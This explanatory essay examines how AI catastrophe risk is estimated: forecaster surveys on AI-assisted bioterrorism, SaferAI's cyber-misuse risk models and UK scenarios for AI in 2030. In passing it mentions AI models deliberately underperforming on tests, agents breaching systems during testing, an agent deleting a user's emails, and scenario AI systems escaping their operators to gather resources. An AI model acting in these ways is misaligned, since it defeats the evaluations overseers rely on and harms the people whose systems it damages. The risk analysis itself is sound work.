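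Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, before the study was published. This met the condition attached to the 1.5% forecast.

It might seem to follow that the experts' estimate of the risk is now 1.5%. For a single consistent forecaster, the figures have to fit together like this:

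P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C)

E is the epidemic and C is the capability. If P(E) is 0.3% and P(E | C) is 1.5%, then P(C) can be at most 20%, because otherwise the first product alone would exceed 0.3%. Someone with these views considers the capability unlikely, and on learning that it has arrived should raise the estimate towards 1.5%. (The published medians may come from different people, so they need not fit together exactly.)

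But the same person could reasonably decide that the test was a less reliable sign of danger than they had thought. Someone who expects a model to beat virologists in 2032 probably imagines a model that also has many other skills an attacker needs, which a model that passes in 2025 may lack.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not simply move to the higher figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after the o3 result was public. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, with no sign of a fivefold increase, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys' panels had different mixes of people, so this doesn't show that anyone ignored the news.

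This second survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to do laboratory tasks of the kind needed to recreate a virus. Of those with both language models and the internet, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the forecasters had expected the models to help much more. Three months after the first survey, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

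The forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak given different results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. A tenfold increase in novices' success would thus raise the estimated risk only about fourfold, which makes sense if an attacker also needs materials, money and a wish to kill. These estimates are more useful than a single figure because they record in advance which laboratory results would change the forecasters' minds, and by how much.

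The forecasters' estimates were much closer together the second time. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that information builds consensus. They may be right, but the participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, so some may just have moved towards the middle of the group.

### Twenty-three per cent of what?

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI specialists, economists, superforecasters and others. An early question described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves hard problems in new ways. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days and outperforms any human software engineer.

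The institute asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each of these scenarios, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the real world. On average, they answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute then announced that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although it had not asked them how likely each scenario was.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. If a poll analyst expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of victory may be 90%.

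Two invented panelists can both answer 23% while disagreeing about how likely dramatic progress is. Anna is sure that AI in 2030 will be somewhere in the middle, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Anna therefore gives no chance to the dramatic future that the headline described, while Ben gives it 23%. Ben might also answer 0% if he thinks the question asks for the most likely share of the vote rather than the average share.

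By 2 December 2025, after the blogger titotal had taken up the same criticism, the institute had corrected both its report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to pick rapid progress. If the experts gave average shares, as Ben did, 23% is also the probability that a panelist drawn at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". That is a forecast about opinions in 2030, which could stay divided however AI turns out.

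One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, defended the question's design by arguing that no official statistic will ever show which of three long descriptions came true, whereas the organisers can count a vote and reward people for predicting it well. This is a good reason to ask about votes, but it doesn't make the answers probabilities of the scenarios.

The post also argued that the slow scenario was not slow. In that scenario, AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. Panelists had no option for less progress, and the label "slow" may have raised their idea of normal progress. The report's author answered that panelists only had to choose the closest match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The software part has come closer since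 then. It resembles a 50% time horizon of eight hours, which METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed in February 2026, though on tidier tasks than most freelancers get. The label could still have biased panelists' answers, even if the scenario comes true. To measure that bias, the institute would have to give different panelists different versions and compare the results. The author said that the panel includes tests of this kind.

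Wording can change answers enormously when probabilities are small. The post cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage. When the survey asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The report's author regards this as a problem specific to measuring small probabilities, separate from the phrasing of scenarios, but most questions about catastrophe involve small probabilities.

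The MIT study may have the same problem. Its experts divided 100 points among five boxes, which makes it hard to express a chance of 1 in 10,000. All 24 risks got more than 5% for catastrophe. These included harm to AI systems themselves, even though the severity scale had no category for such harm and several experts wrote that they were unsure what the question meant. This suggests that the answer format accounts for part of each figure. If it inflates all the figures about equally, the differences between risks may still be accurate, but the probabilities themselves would be too high.

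### Can an unprecedented event have a probability?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have a more fundamental objection to probabilities of AI catastrophe. They argue that a forecast needs a basis, usually a reference class, a theory or a track record, and that these probabilities have none of them.

A reference class is a set of similar past cases. Car insurers have millions of these, but there are none for an AI takeover, and the proposed substitutes, such as earlier inventions or the arrival of a more intelligent species, lead to very different answers. Forecasters can also use a theory instead of past cases, as astronomers do when they calculate whether a newly found asteroid will hit the Earth. Rasmussen's team had some of each for reactors, since they knew how often pumps and valves fail and how melted fuel behaves. Nobody has comparable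 equations for how AI and society will affect each other. A track record is a long list of earlier forecasts of the same kind with known results, which can't exist for catastrophes.

Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They say the estimates for some risks are especially hard to calibrate because there are no historical rates, but they note that other risks on their list have precedents. Cybercrime, for example, has a long history of losses that forecasters can use as a starting point.

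Defenders of forecasting have at least three replies. One uses Kaplan and Garrick's definition of probability as a degree of confidence, which covers events that have never happened. Under this definition "0.3%" is a meaningful statement, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it is accurate, and the definition doesn't settle that.

Another reply is that officials have to judge the risk whether or not they write down an estimate. A government that decides against compulsory DNA screening has acted as if the danger were small. If it states a number, others can ask for its reasons and dispute them. This is a strong case for making estimates explicit, but a precise figure can also give a guess more authority than it deserves, particularly when a headline repeats it without saying what it measures.

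The third reply is that forecasters can test parts of the chain even if they can't test the end of it. The biorisk studies did this twice and found large errors in opposite directions. Participants expected models to match virologists on a written test years later than they did, and expected models to help novices in the laboratory more than they did. Neither error shows whether 0.3% is too high or too low, but they suggest that the experts understood the links between test scores, laboratory skill and danger less well than a single figure implies.

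Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies most strongly when someone treats a panel's figure as an engineering estimate. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that most established risk management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, drew the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation. Those industries apply their limits to estimates based largely on tested parts and recorded failures. The panel's 10% is based on opinion, covers purely financial losses, and is a threshold that Saeri and colleagues call descriptive. It can justify examining a risk more closely, but not concluding that the risk has exceeded a limit.

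The uncertainty matters more for some decisions than for others. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1% a year, a 200-fold spread. Suppose that an outbreak would kill 100,000 people, that a safeguard would halve the risk, and that a government will spend up to $10 million to save a life. The safeguard would save an expected 2.5 lives a year at the low end of the range, 150 at the median and 500 at the high end. If it costs $500 million a year, it must save at least 50 lives a year to be worth buying, which it does at the median but not at the low end. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the panel can't settle that decision. If it costs $20 million a year, it needs to save only two lives a year, so it is worth buying anywhere in the range.

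## Models that trace the path from capability to harm

An expert who puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted disaster at 0.3% has to consider all at once how many people would attempt one, which steps AI would make easier, what would still stop them, and how much damage a successful attempt would do. With a causal risk model, analysts write down the steps between a capability and a harm, estimate each one separately, and calculate the total risk. Two people who disagree about the total can then look for the step they disagree on.

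### Trees and networks

The event trees and fault trees that Rasmussen's team used for reactors work in opposite directions. An event tree starts with one event, such as the theft of an employee's password, and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. The chance of reaching the end of a branch is the product of the chances along it. A fault tree starts with the bad outcome and works back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient.

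Suppose a gang wants to encrypt a hospital's files and demand a ransom. It has to get into the network, gain an administrator's rights and run its encryption program, so these three steps meet at an AND gate. It can get in through a fraudulent email, which works 30% of the time, or through a flaw in the hospital's website, which works 20% of the time. If the gang tries both and the two are independent, its chance of getting in is:

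1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.44

With a 50% chance of gaining the rights and an 80% chance of running the program, the whole attack succeeds about 18% of the time.

Multiplying probabilities like this gives the wrong answer when the same factor affects several steps. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and pass each of two steps 60% of the time, while the other half pass each step 20% of the time. The average pass rate for each step is 40%, so multiplying gives a 16% chance of passing both. The true chance is 20%, because skilled gangs pass both steps 36% of the time and the others 4%.

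A Bayesian network can represent the shared cause as a diagram in which arrows run from "skill" to each step, and each step has a table of probabilities for skilled and unskilled gangs. Analysts can also use the network to infer skill from results. A gang that has passed the first step has a 75% probability of being skilled, so its chance of passing the second step rises from 40% to 50%. Analysts can revise their estimates in the same way when a new test result or incident report arrives.

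### SaferAI's six steps

The French nonprofit SaferAI uses all three tools in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to cyber attacks. Its core is one equation:

yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

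Modest increases in several factors can together produce a large increase in expected harm, because the factors are multiplied. If 100 gangs each make 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises each factor by half, to 150 gangs, 7.5 attempts, 3% and $1.5 million, the expected harm rises to about $51 million a year, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1.

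The analysts begin by choosing scenarios, here meaning chains of events that each end in one harm. They describe each scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack. SaferAI's lists of these allow 560 combinations, so it keeps only those that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI. It grades attackers on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from level 1, hobbyists who spend a few days and up to $1,000 on an operation, to level 5, the best units of leading states.

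Next, the analysts divide each scenario into the four factors and split the probability of success into steps. For cyber attacks they use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 groups, such as getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines. They include a step only if failing at it would end the attack. Finer steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But they tie the estimate to particular routes, whereas an expert asked only whether a state's hackers would get in can allow for routes nobody listed.

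The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the value each factor would have without AI. SaferAI takes the figures from government agencies, security companies and past cases, and a specialist reviews each set. To test the review, SaferAI gave one specialist a scenario in which it had falsified three of the twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, though he knew that some numbers might be false. For the step of running malicious code, SaferAI had changed its estimate from 50% to 85%, and he proposed 60%. He may have believed 60% was right, or the false figure may have pulled his answer upwards. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that showing reviewers a finished set of numbers can bias them in this way.

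The analysts then choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities they can use to infer how much AI changes each factor. Murray and colleagues considered two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Most of the others use multiple-choice questions or have a language model mark the answers.

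To estimate uplift, the analysts rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and select about five. For each task, they ask experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably do that task and all easier ones, but usually fails at harder ones. The experts then estimate how likely attackers with that model would be to get through a given step. Their answers form a table that converts a benchmark score into a value for each factor. Analysts can use the table for a new AI model, or one that doesn't exist yet, without questioning the experts again. The resulting forecast is conditional on attackers having unrestricted use of an AI model with that score.

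### Carrying the uncertainty through

The last step combines the estimates. For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. SaferAI fits a curve to these answers. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of gangs, it uses a curve whose mean is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

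If the number of gangs could be as low as 50 or as high as 300, and is most likely 100, the mean is 125. The mean is higher than the best guess because the range extends further above that guess than below it. Multiplying the experts' best guesses together would therefore give too low a total.

SaferAI instead runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing one value for each factor from its curve and multiplying the four values, thousands of times. Suppose each of the four factors in the $10 million example has a 90% range from a third of its central value to three times that value. Multiplying the four low ends gives $0.12 million, and multiplying the four high ends gives $810 million. Results that extreme are very unlikely if the errors are independent, because all four factors would have to be far off in the same direction. If the uncertainty is also symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, 90% of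 the simulated results lie between about $1.1 million and $90 million. The median is still $10 million, but the mean is about $24 million because a few very high results raise it.

SaferAI's simulation takes all the factors in each draw from the same expert, because averaging the experts' answers factor by factor can give a much lower estimate than averaging their forecasts. Suppose one expert thinks every factor is half its central value, and another thinks every factor is one and a half times that value. The first expects losses of about $0.6 million a year and the second about $51 million, so the average of their forecasts is about $26 million. Averaging their answers factor by factor would give only $10 million.

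The resulting distribution shows how unsure the experts are about average yearly losses, but not how much losses vary from year to year. SaferAI concedes that its method probably underestimates the risk from rare, very large losses, and recommends modelling them separately.

### Nine kinds of cyber attack

Murray and colleagues built nine risk models. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These specialists estimated uplift for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small firms. Each specialist estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving 50 sets of estimates per person. They did this twice, with a discussion led by superforecasters between the rounds, following a variant of the Delphi method.

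For the other eight risk models, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the experts. It answered as five invented specialists, such as a tester who attacks companies at their request, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. Claude also produced estimates for the small-firm model, so that they could be compared with the human panel's.

The researchers compared expected losses without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI model that solves both the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, and OpenAI's o3 had the best result on BountyBench, at 12.5%. The table shows how the best AI of the time changed the estimated losses.

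| Attack | Attacker's level (1–5) | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting invoice payments after a phishing email | 1 | Up, the largest increase |
| Stealing data with bought passwords, then extortion | 2 | Up |
| Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | 2 | Up |
| Flooding a company's servers with traffic | 3 | Up |
| Ransomware against a small firm | 3 | Up |
| Ransomware against a large firm | 3 | Down |
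| Blackout at a regional power company | 4 | Up |
| Blackout at a power company serving several states | 4 | Up |
| Stealing missile and aircraft designs | 5 | Down |

Estimated losses rose in seven of the nine risk models. They were much higher still with an AI model that solves both benchmarks. The spread of the estimates grew with capability in almost every risk model, and none of the four factors accounted for most of it. Better data on just one factor, such as the number of attackers, would therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place.

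The largest estimated increase, for phishing, is also one of the hardest to trust. The language model's stated rationale is that AI already helps criminals research their victims and write personalized emails. That is plausible, but Cybench and BountyBench don't test deception, so their scores are at most indirect evidence of how well an AI model writes a convincing email. The estimate therefore relies mainly on the language model's general knowledge.

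The two decreases are doubtful for a different reason. The language model's explanation was that AI tools of 2025 could mislead expert attackers and slow them down. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the mean even if the most likely value rises. Suppose the baseline for the number of gangs has a lowest value of 50, a most likely value of 100 and a highest value of 600, for a mean of 175. If the estimates with AI are 80, 110 and 150, the mean falls by 36% to about 112, even though the most likely value rises by 10%. The narrower, more symmetrical ranges could also have hidden part of the increase in the other seven.

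Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change, comparing logarithms because the factors multiply. If AI doubled the number of gangs and raised the success rate by half, losses would triple, and the number of gangs would account for 63% of the change. Across the nine risk models, no factor was always the largest contributor, and the number of attempts per attacker never was. The reasons the language model generated for this included the risk of being caught and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks. Among the steps of an attack, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, though this varied widely between the risk models.

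The two pairs of small and large targets were meant to show whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims. The ransomware pair showed little sign of this, since the number of gangs attacking small firms grew while the number attacking large firms hardly changed. For power companies, the number of attackers grew faster against large companies, but the number of successful attacks grew faster against small ones.

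### Human and machine estimates

For the small-firm model, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack differed far more, and were up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies these quantities, so if the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack were each 55% lower, the total would be 11 times lower. The human experts' predicted increase in losses was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. Their distribution was also so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile.

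It isn't clear which set of estimates is better. The language model's five characters agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this may only be because they were too alike. The language model also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI model that could do a harder task, even though it had been told that this AI model could do all the easier ones too. The researchers suggest that the language model may have been judging how relevant each task was, or that their ranking of the tasks by difficulty was wrong.

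The human experts also made odd choices. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value with AI that was a third of it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average should have given wider ranges, since they had reason to doubt themselves. Some did, but for others the width of the range had almost no relationship to the distance from the average.

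SaferAI also checked the language model's consistency by having it estimate uplift for the same AI models from Cybench scores and then from BountyBench scores. The two sets of estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This makes the estimates repeatable, but both sets could still be wrong in the same way.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and they describe the results as illustrative, not as forecasts of real losses. They do consider the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which attacks deserve attention first. But comparisons also need care, because the problem with narrow ranges is worst where the baseline was most skewed and can therefore change the order of the nine attacks as well as the size of each estimate.

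### Other designs

Work from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, starts closer to the harm. Luca Righetti's *Dual-use AI capabilities and the risk of bioterrorism* and John Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the risk of AI-enabled computer worms*, both from 2025, estimate what a hypothetical test result would imply about the risk of a catastrophe. (A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next.) According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, one such result is that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The output is the resulting increase in the probability of a catastrophe, such as an epidemic started by a lone terrorist.

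Any figure for uplift has to be read against its baseline. An increase of ten percentage points multiplies the number of capable people by eleven if the baseline is 1%, but raises it by only a quarter if the baseline is 40%. The Active Site trial with novices is the kind of evidence such a risk model needs, but these trials are slow and expensive, and their results apply only to the AI models that the participants used.

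Krystal Jackson and others at the University of California, Berkeley designed a Bayesian network for setting risk thresholds. The network includes the state of defences and safeguards as well as AI capabilities. It calculates the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold at which regulators would act, for instance by pausing a release or ordering an audit. Including defences is an advantage over SaferAI's cyber models, but each additional influence on a variable increases the number of probabilities that experts must estimate. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no influences needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, which is more than experts can estimate carefully.

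Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), give up precise probabilities. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's features, grouped into its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has access to and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forward from each feature to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. For the probability of a harm, they multiply three terms:

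P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

They then place the result in a band that covers a wide range of odds, combine it with a level of severity, and record the assumptions. If the three terms are 50%, 10% and 1%, the product is 0.05%, which would fall in a band from 0.01% to 0.1%. If the last term were really 1.5%, the product would be 0.075%, still in the same band. Bands reflect how little the assessors know, but they can't show an improvement that stays within one band, such as a safeguard that cuts the risk from 0.09% to 0.02%. SaferAI's paper also warns that such a systematic search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

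In *A framework for evaluating emerging cyberattack capabilities of AI* (2025), Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues measure how much AI reduces the money, time and knowledge an attack takes, instead of estimating probabilities. They used more than 12,000 real cases of attempted AI use in cyber attacks to choose typical attacks, then asked experts which steps take at least a tenth of the attacker's resources. They measured AI's effect on those steps. If finding a flaw accounts for $60,000 of a $100,000 attack, AI that makes this step 90% cheaper reduces the total to $46,000. Making a $2,000 email 90% cheaper would save only $1,800. SaferAI prefers probabilities because money, time and knowledge are hard to convert into one unit.

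| Design | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Benchmark scores, past attacks, experts' estimates | Distribution of expected yearly losses |
| GovAI | Hypothetical results of benchmarks or uplift studies | Change in the probability of a catastrophe |
| Berkeley network | Capabilities, safeguards and defences | Probability of crossing a threshold |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Features of an AI system | Bands of likelihood and severity |
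| Rodriguez and colleagues | Past cases, the cost of each step | Saving to the attacker at the expensive steps |

These outputs are hard to compare. If two groups modelled the same attack, and one reported $40 million in yearly losses while the other reported a 12% chance of crossing a threshold, readers couldn't tell from those numbers whether the groups disagreed. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop on these problems with 22 experts and found no agreement on which structure suits which kind of risk.

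### When the factors affect one another

SaferAI's equation treats the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage as independent once the AI's benchmark scores are fixed. In practice, a higher success rate is likely to attract more attackers. Suppose an attacker spends $15,000 on an attack that yields a $500,000 ransom if it succeeds. At a 2% success rate, the expected income is $10,000, so the attack loses money on average. At 4%, the expected income is $20,000, and others with similar costs have a reason to start. Doubling the success rate might then triple the number of attackers, and total damage would rise sixfold instead of twofold.

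SaferAI's experts can allow for some of this when they estimate how many gangs there would be at each level of AI capability, but within the simulation, a draw with a high success rate is no more likely to come with many gangs. Modelling every such link would take a lot more work, because somebody has to estimate each correlation, usually with even less data than there is for the factors themselves. Jackson and colleagues point out that five factors have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten factors have forty-five.

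Some errors also affect every estimate at once. If an AI model deliberately underperforms in tests, or the testers fail to bring out what it can do, its benchmark scores will be too low, and so will the risk estimates from all nine risk models. SaferAI's networks don't yet include the probability of such a failure, which SaferAI expects would outweigh every other uncertainty if included.

Murray and colleagues also kept defences fixed, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be a fair assumption for a small power company over one year, but it becomes less reasonable over longer periods. If losses of $51 million led firms to fix their software, and the fixes halved the attackers' success rate, the next year's losses would fall to about $25 million. Attackers would then have to change their methods or give up.

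An ordinary Bayesian network can't represent that loop because its arrows can't form a cycle. Analysts can get around this by making a copy of the network for each year, with arrows from one year's losses to the next year's defences. But they would then need to estimate how strongly firms respond to losses, which is difficult because firms differ so much that a large bank might respond within days and a small clinic not at all.

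### Paths that nobody drew

A risk model can only add up the paths its authors included. Engineers sometimes give an OR gate a "leak", a small probability that the outcome happens in a way the diagram doesn't show. It serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's extra row for mishaps nobody thought of. SaferAI acknowledges that its diagrams omit some paths but sets the leak to zero for simplicity.

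All nine of SaferAI's cyber scenarios start with a person or group that decides to attack someone, so they can miss incidents like the 2026 breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke in during a test, and no criminal had chosen the target. Better estimates of the four factors would not have helped to predict this, because the equation did not cover such an event. In December 2025, SaferAI argued that new kinds of attack would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months. By October 2026, AI agents had breached hundreds of systems, so this was a poor assumption for counting incidents, though it might still hold for financial losses.

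New targets cause a related problem. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any amount of uplift still gives zero. Analysts have to estimate directly how many amateurs would attack once AI made it possible.

The nine results also do not add up to the total risk from cyber attacks, because Murray and colleagues had to define each target and attack narrowly to make the questions answerable. To estimate how much a new AI model would raise losses worldwide, a developer would need many more risk models and would have to avoid counting the same attack twice. For example, a gang in one scenario may install ransomware using passwords that criminals stole in another.

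### When the indicators stop informing

SaferAI looks for benchmarks on which the best AI models still fail at many tasks. AI models soon solve most of the tasks on such benchmarks, as the cyber tests of 2026 showed. SaferAI's scale ends at an AI model that solves all of Cybench and BountyBench, so any more capable model gets the same estimate. The AI models that broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in December 2026 can probably solve nearly all of Cybench too. If so, the scale can no longer distinguish them from their successors, although the difference may matter a great deal to a defender.

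Replacing a benchmark means questioning the experts again, since their answers apply only to the tasks they saw. The choice of benchmark also affects the results. As tasks got harder, the experts' estimates rose more steeply for factors linked to BountyBench than for those linked to Cybench. The difference may arise because BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks, or because its five selected tasks cover a wider range of difficulty. An AI model can also fail an easy task and solve a harder one, in which case it has no exact place on the scale and the analysts have to approximate.

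### Checking against real losses

Risk models of cyber attacks are hard to test against actual losses, because losses vary a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. Murray and colleagues cite reports by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, that ransomware payments reached a record of more than $1 billion in 2023 and fell by 36% the following year, while AI models kept improving. If losses can normally change by a third or more from one year to the next, a predicted increase of 50% would be hard to confirm or rule out in a single year.

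A prediction of a much larger effect would be easier to check. SaferAI says that if a risk model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and consistent loss records showed no effect, that would be strong evidence against the model. One of its ransomware models predicts that attacks per gang will rise substantially once AI solves all of BountyBench, and security companies would notice a rise that large. Such a rise would not prove the risk model right, though, because AI capabilities and attacks are both changing quickly, and attackers may be using an older open-weight AI model instead of the newest one.

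SaferAI prefers to test the models by publishing predictions before someone runs an uplift study, then comparing them with the results. Such a study could check single links, for instance whether AI raises a novice's chance of getting into a network from 20% to 30%. It couldn't check how many criminals would try or how much damage they would do, which is where the estimates differed most. Nobody can run a realistic trial of a state's best hackers attacking a weapons manufacturer, so some of the nine risk models will remain largely untested.

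### What an explicit structure is good for

The modellers' main reply is that an uncertain estimate is more useful when its workings are shown. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing detailed estimates will let experts find where they disagree. If one expert expects yearly losses of $10 million and another $40 million, the risk model may show that they agree on everything except the number of gangs. They can then look for police records or intelligence on gangs instead of arguing about how dangerous AI is.

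The human panel gives this reply some support. Its members disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew for more capable AI. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of gangs has no such limit. Still, the pattern suggests that further evidence would be most useful on the quantities, which a single overall estimate from each expert could not have shown.

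This is a good answer to the complaint that the inputs are guesses. It partly answers the objection about independence, because a critic can propose adding a missing arrow. It works less well for omitted paths and defenders' responses. The experts fill in a diagram that somebody else drew, and they may agree on every number in it while thinking that it leaves out the most important thing, so the method would show agreement where there is none. Even when the method finds a disagreement, settling who is right still takes data on real attacks.

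One easy check would be to ask the same experts for the total directly, before they see the calculated result. If the steps multiply to $10 million but most experts say $100 million, either they are allowing for something the diagram omits or they are bad at judging totals. Their reasons would help show which. SaferAI's own discussion of detail supports trying this, because SaferAI accepts there that broad questions can capture routes that narrow ones miss.

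Some conclusions from these risk models also depend less on accurate estimates than others. In SaferAI's equation, a safeguard that halves the success rate halves the losses, whether there are 100 gangs or 1,000. A comparison between two safeguards against the same attack can therefore be sound even when the estimated dollar loss is wrong by a factor of ten. The comparison fails if gangs respond to one safeguard by making twice as many attempts, so a defender would have to judge the gangs' response separately.

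## Scenarios of the future, and how to test a policy against them

Murray and colleagues kept defences fixed in their cyber risk models, so their results describe a world much like that of 2025. Someone planning how to protect hospitals in 2030 also has to consider worlds where criminals can download the best AI models, or where governments have agreed on safety rules. The MIT study briefly described two futures to its experts. Planners usually want several, detailed enough to work out what each would mean for their field.

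### Building a set

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has drawn up two sets of five scenarios for AI in 2030. It drafted the first set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It replaced that set in June 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

For the first set, the team looked for "critical uncertainties", highly important factors with uncertain outcomes. It found 27 and grouped them into five: how capable AI systems become, who has access to them, how safe they are, how much people use them, and how far countries cooperate. The team used anything the experts expected in every future, such as further gains in capability over the next few years, as background for all the scenarios.

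The team then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each of the five factors, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. That was too many to write out, so the team compared every outcome with every other and dropped combinations that made little sense. Experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative among the 13 that remained. The team then wrote these up as stories and scored each factor from 1 to 5.

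Ruling out a single pair of outcomes, such as unsafe AI that everybody uses, removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors can still vary in 2³ ways. One wrong judgement can therefore exclude a quarter of the possible futures. In 2023, the experts thought low safety would lead to low use, because people avoid systems they don't trust, and none of the five scenarios combined very poor safety with heavy use. The 2026 set includes such a future, in which an arms race pushes governments and companies to adopt AI they can't control.

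For the 2026 set, GO-Science kept the five factors with small changes and added a sixth, job losses, because a firm can use AI heavily without dismissing anyone. Six factors, each rated on a five-point scale, have 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so five scenarios cover very few. Both sets leave out new action by the UK government so that officials can add a policy and ask what it would change.

Variety matters more than likelihood when choosing scenarios like these. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* presents another set of five, chosen partly because they differ, which range from a new "AI winter", when progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion. The number of scenarios in such a set that end badly therefore doesn't indicate how likely a bad ending is.

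### The five futures of the 2026 set

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A 5 for security means AI mostly stays under control and misuse is limited, while a 5 for job losses means AI replaces large numbers of workers. Each scale runs from the lowest to the highest outcome that GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI much more capable than that of early 2026.

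Slow Burn and Open Frontier have about the same hazard but very different levels of risk. In both, progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code and beats experts at cybersecurity, but still struggles with open-ended work. In Slow Burn, an agent might delete its user's emails, and AI-enabled attacks are common, but defenders mostly keep up. In Open Frontier, open-weight models nearly match the best closed ones. Criminals remove the safeguards and automate hacking campaigns that would otherwise take weeks, attackers outpace defenders, and a few AI systems escape their operators and gather their own resources. The same open models also make AI cheap for small firms and reduce Britain's dependence on American suppliers, so restricting them would reduce these benefits.

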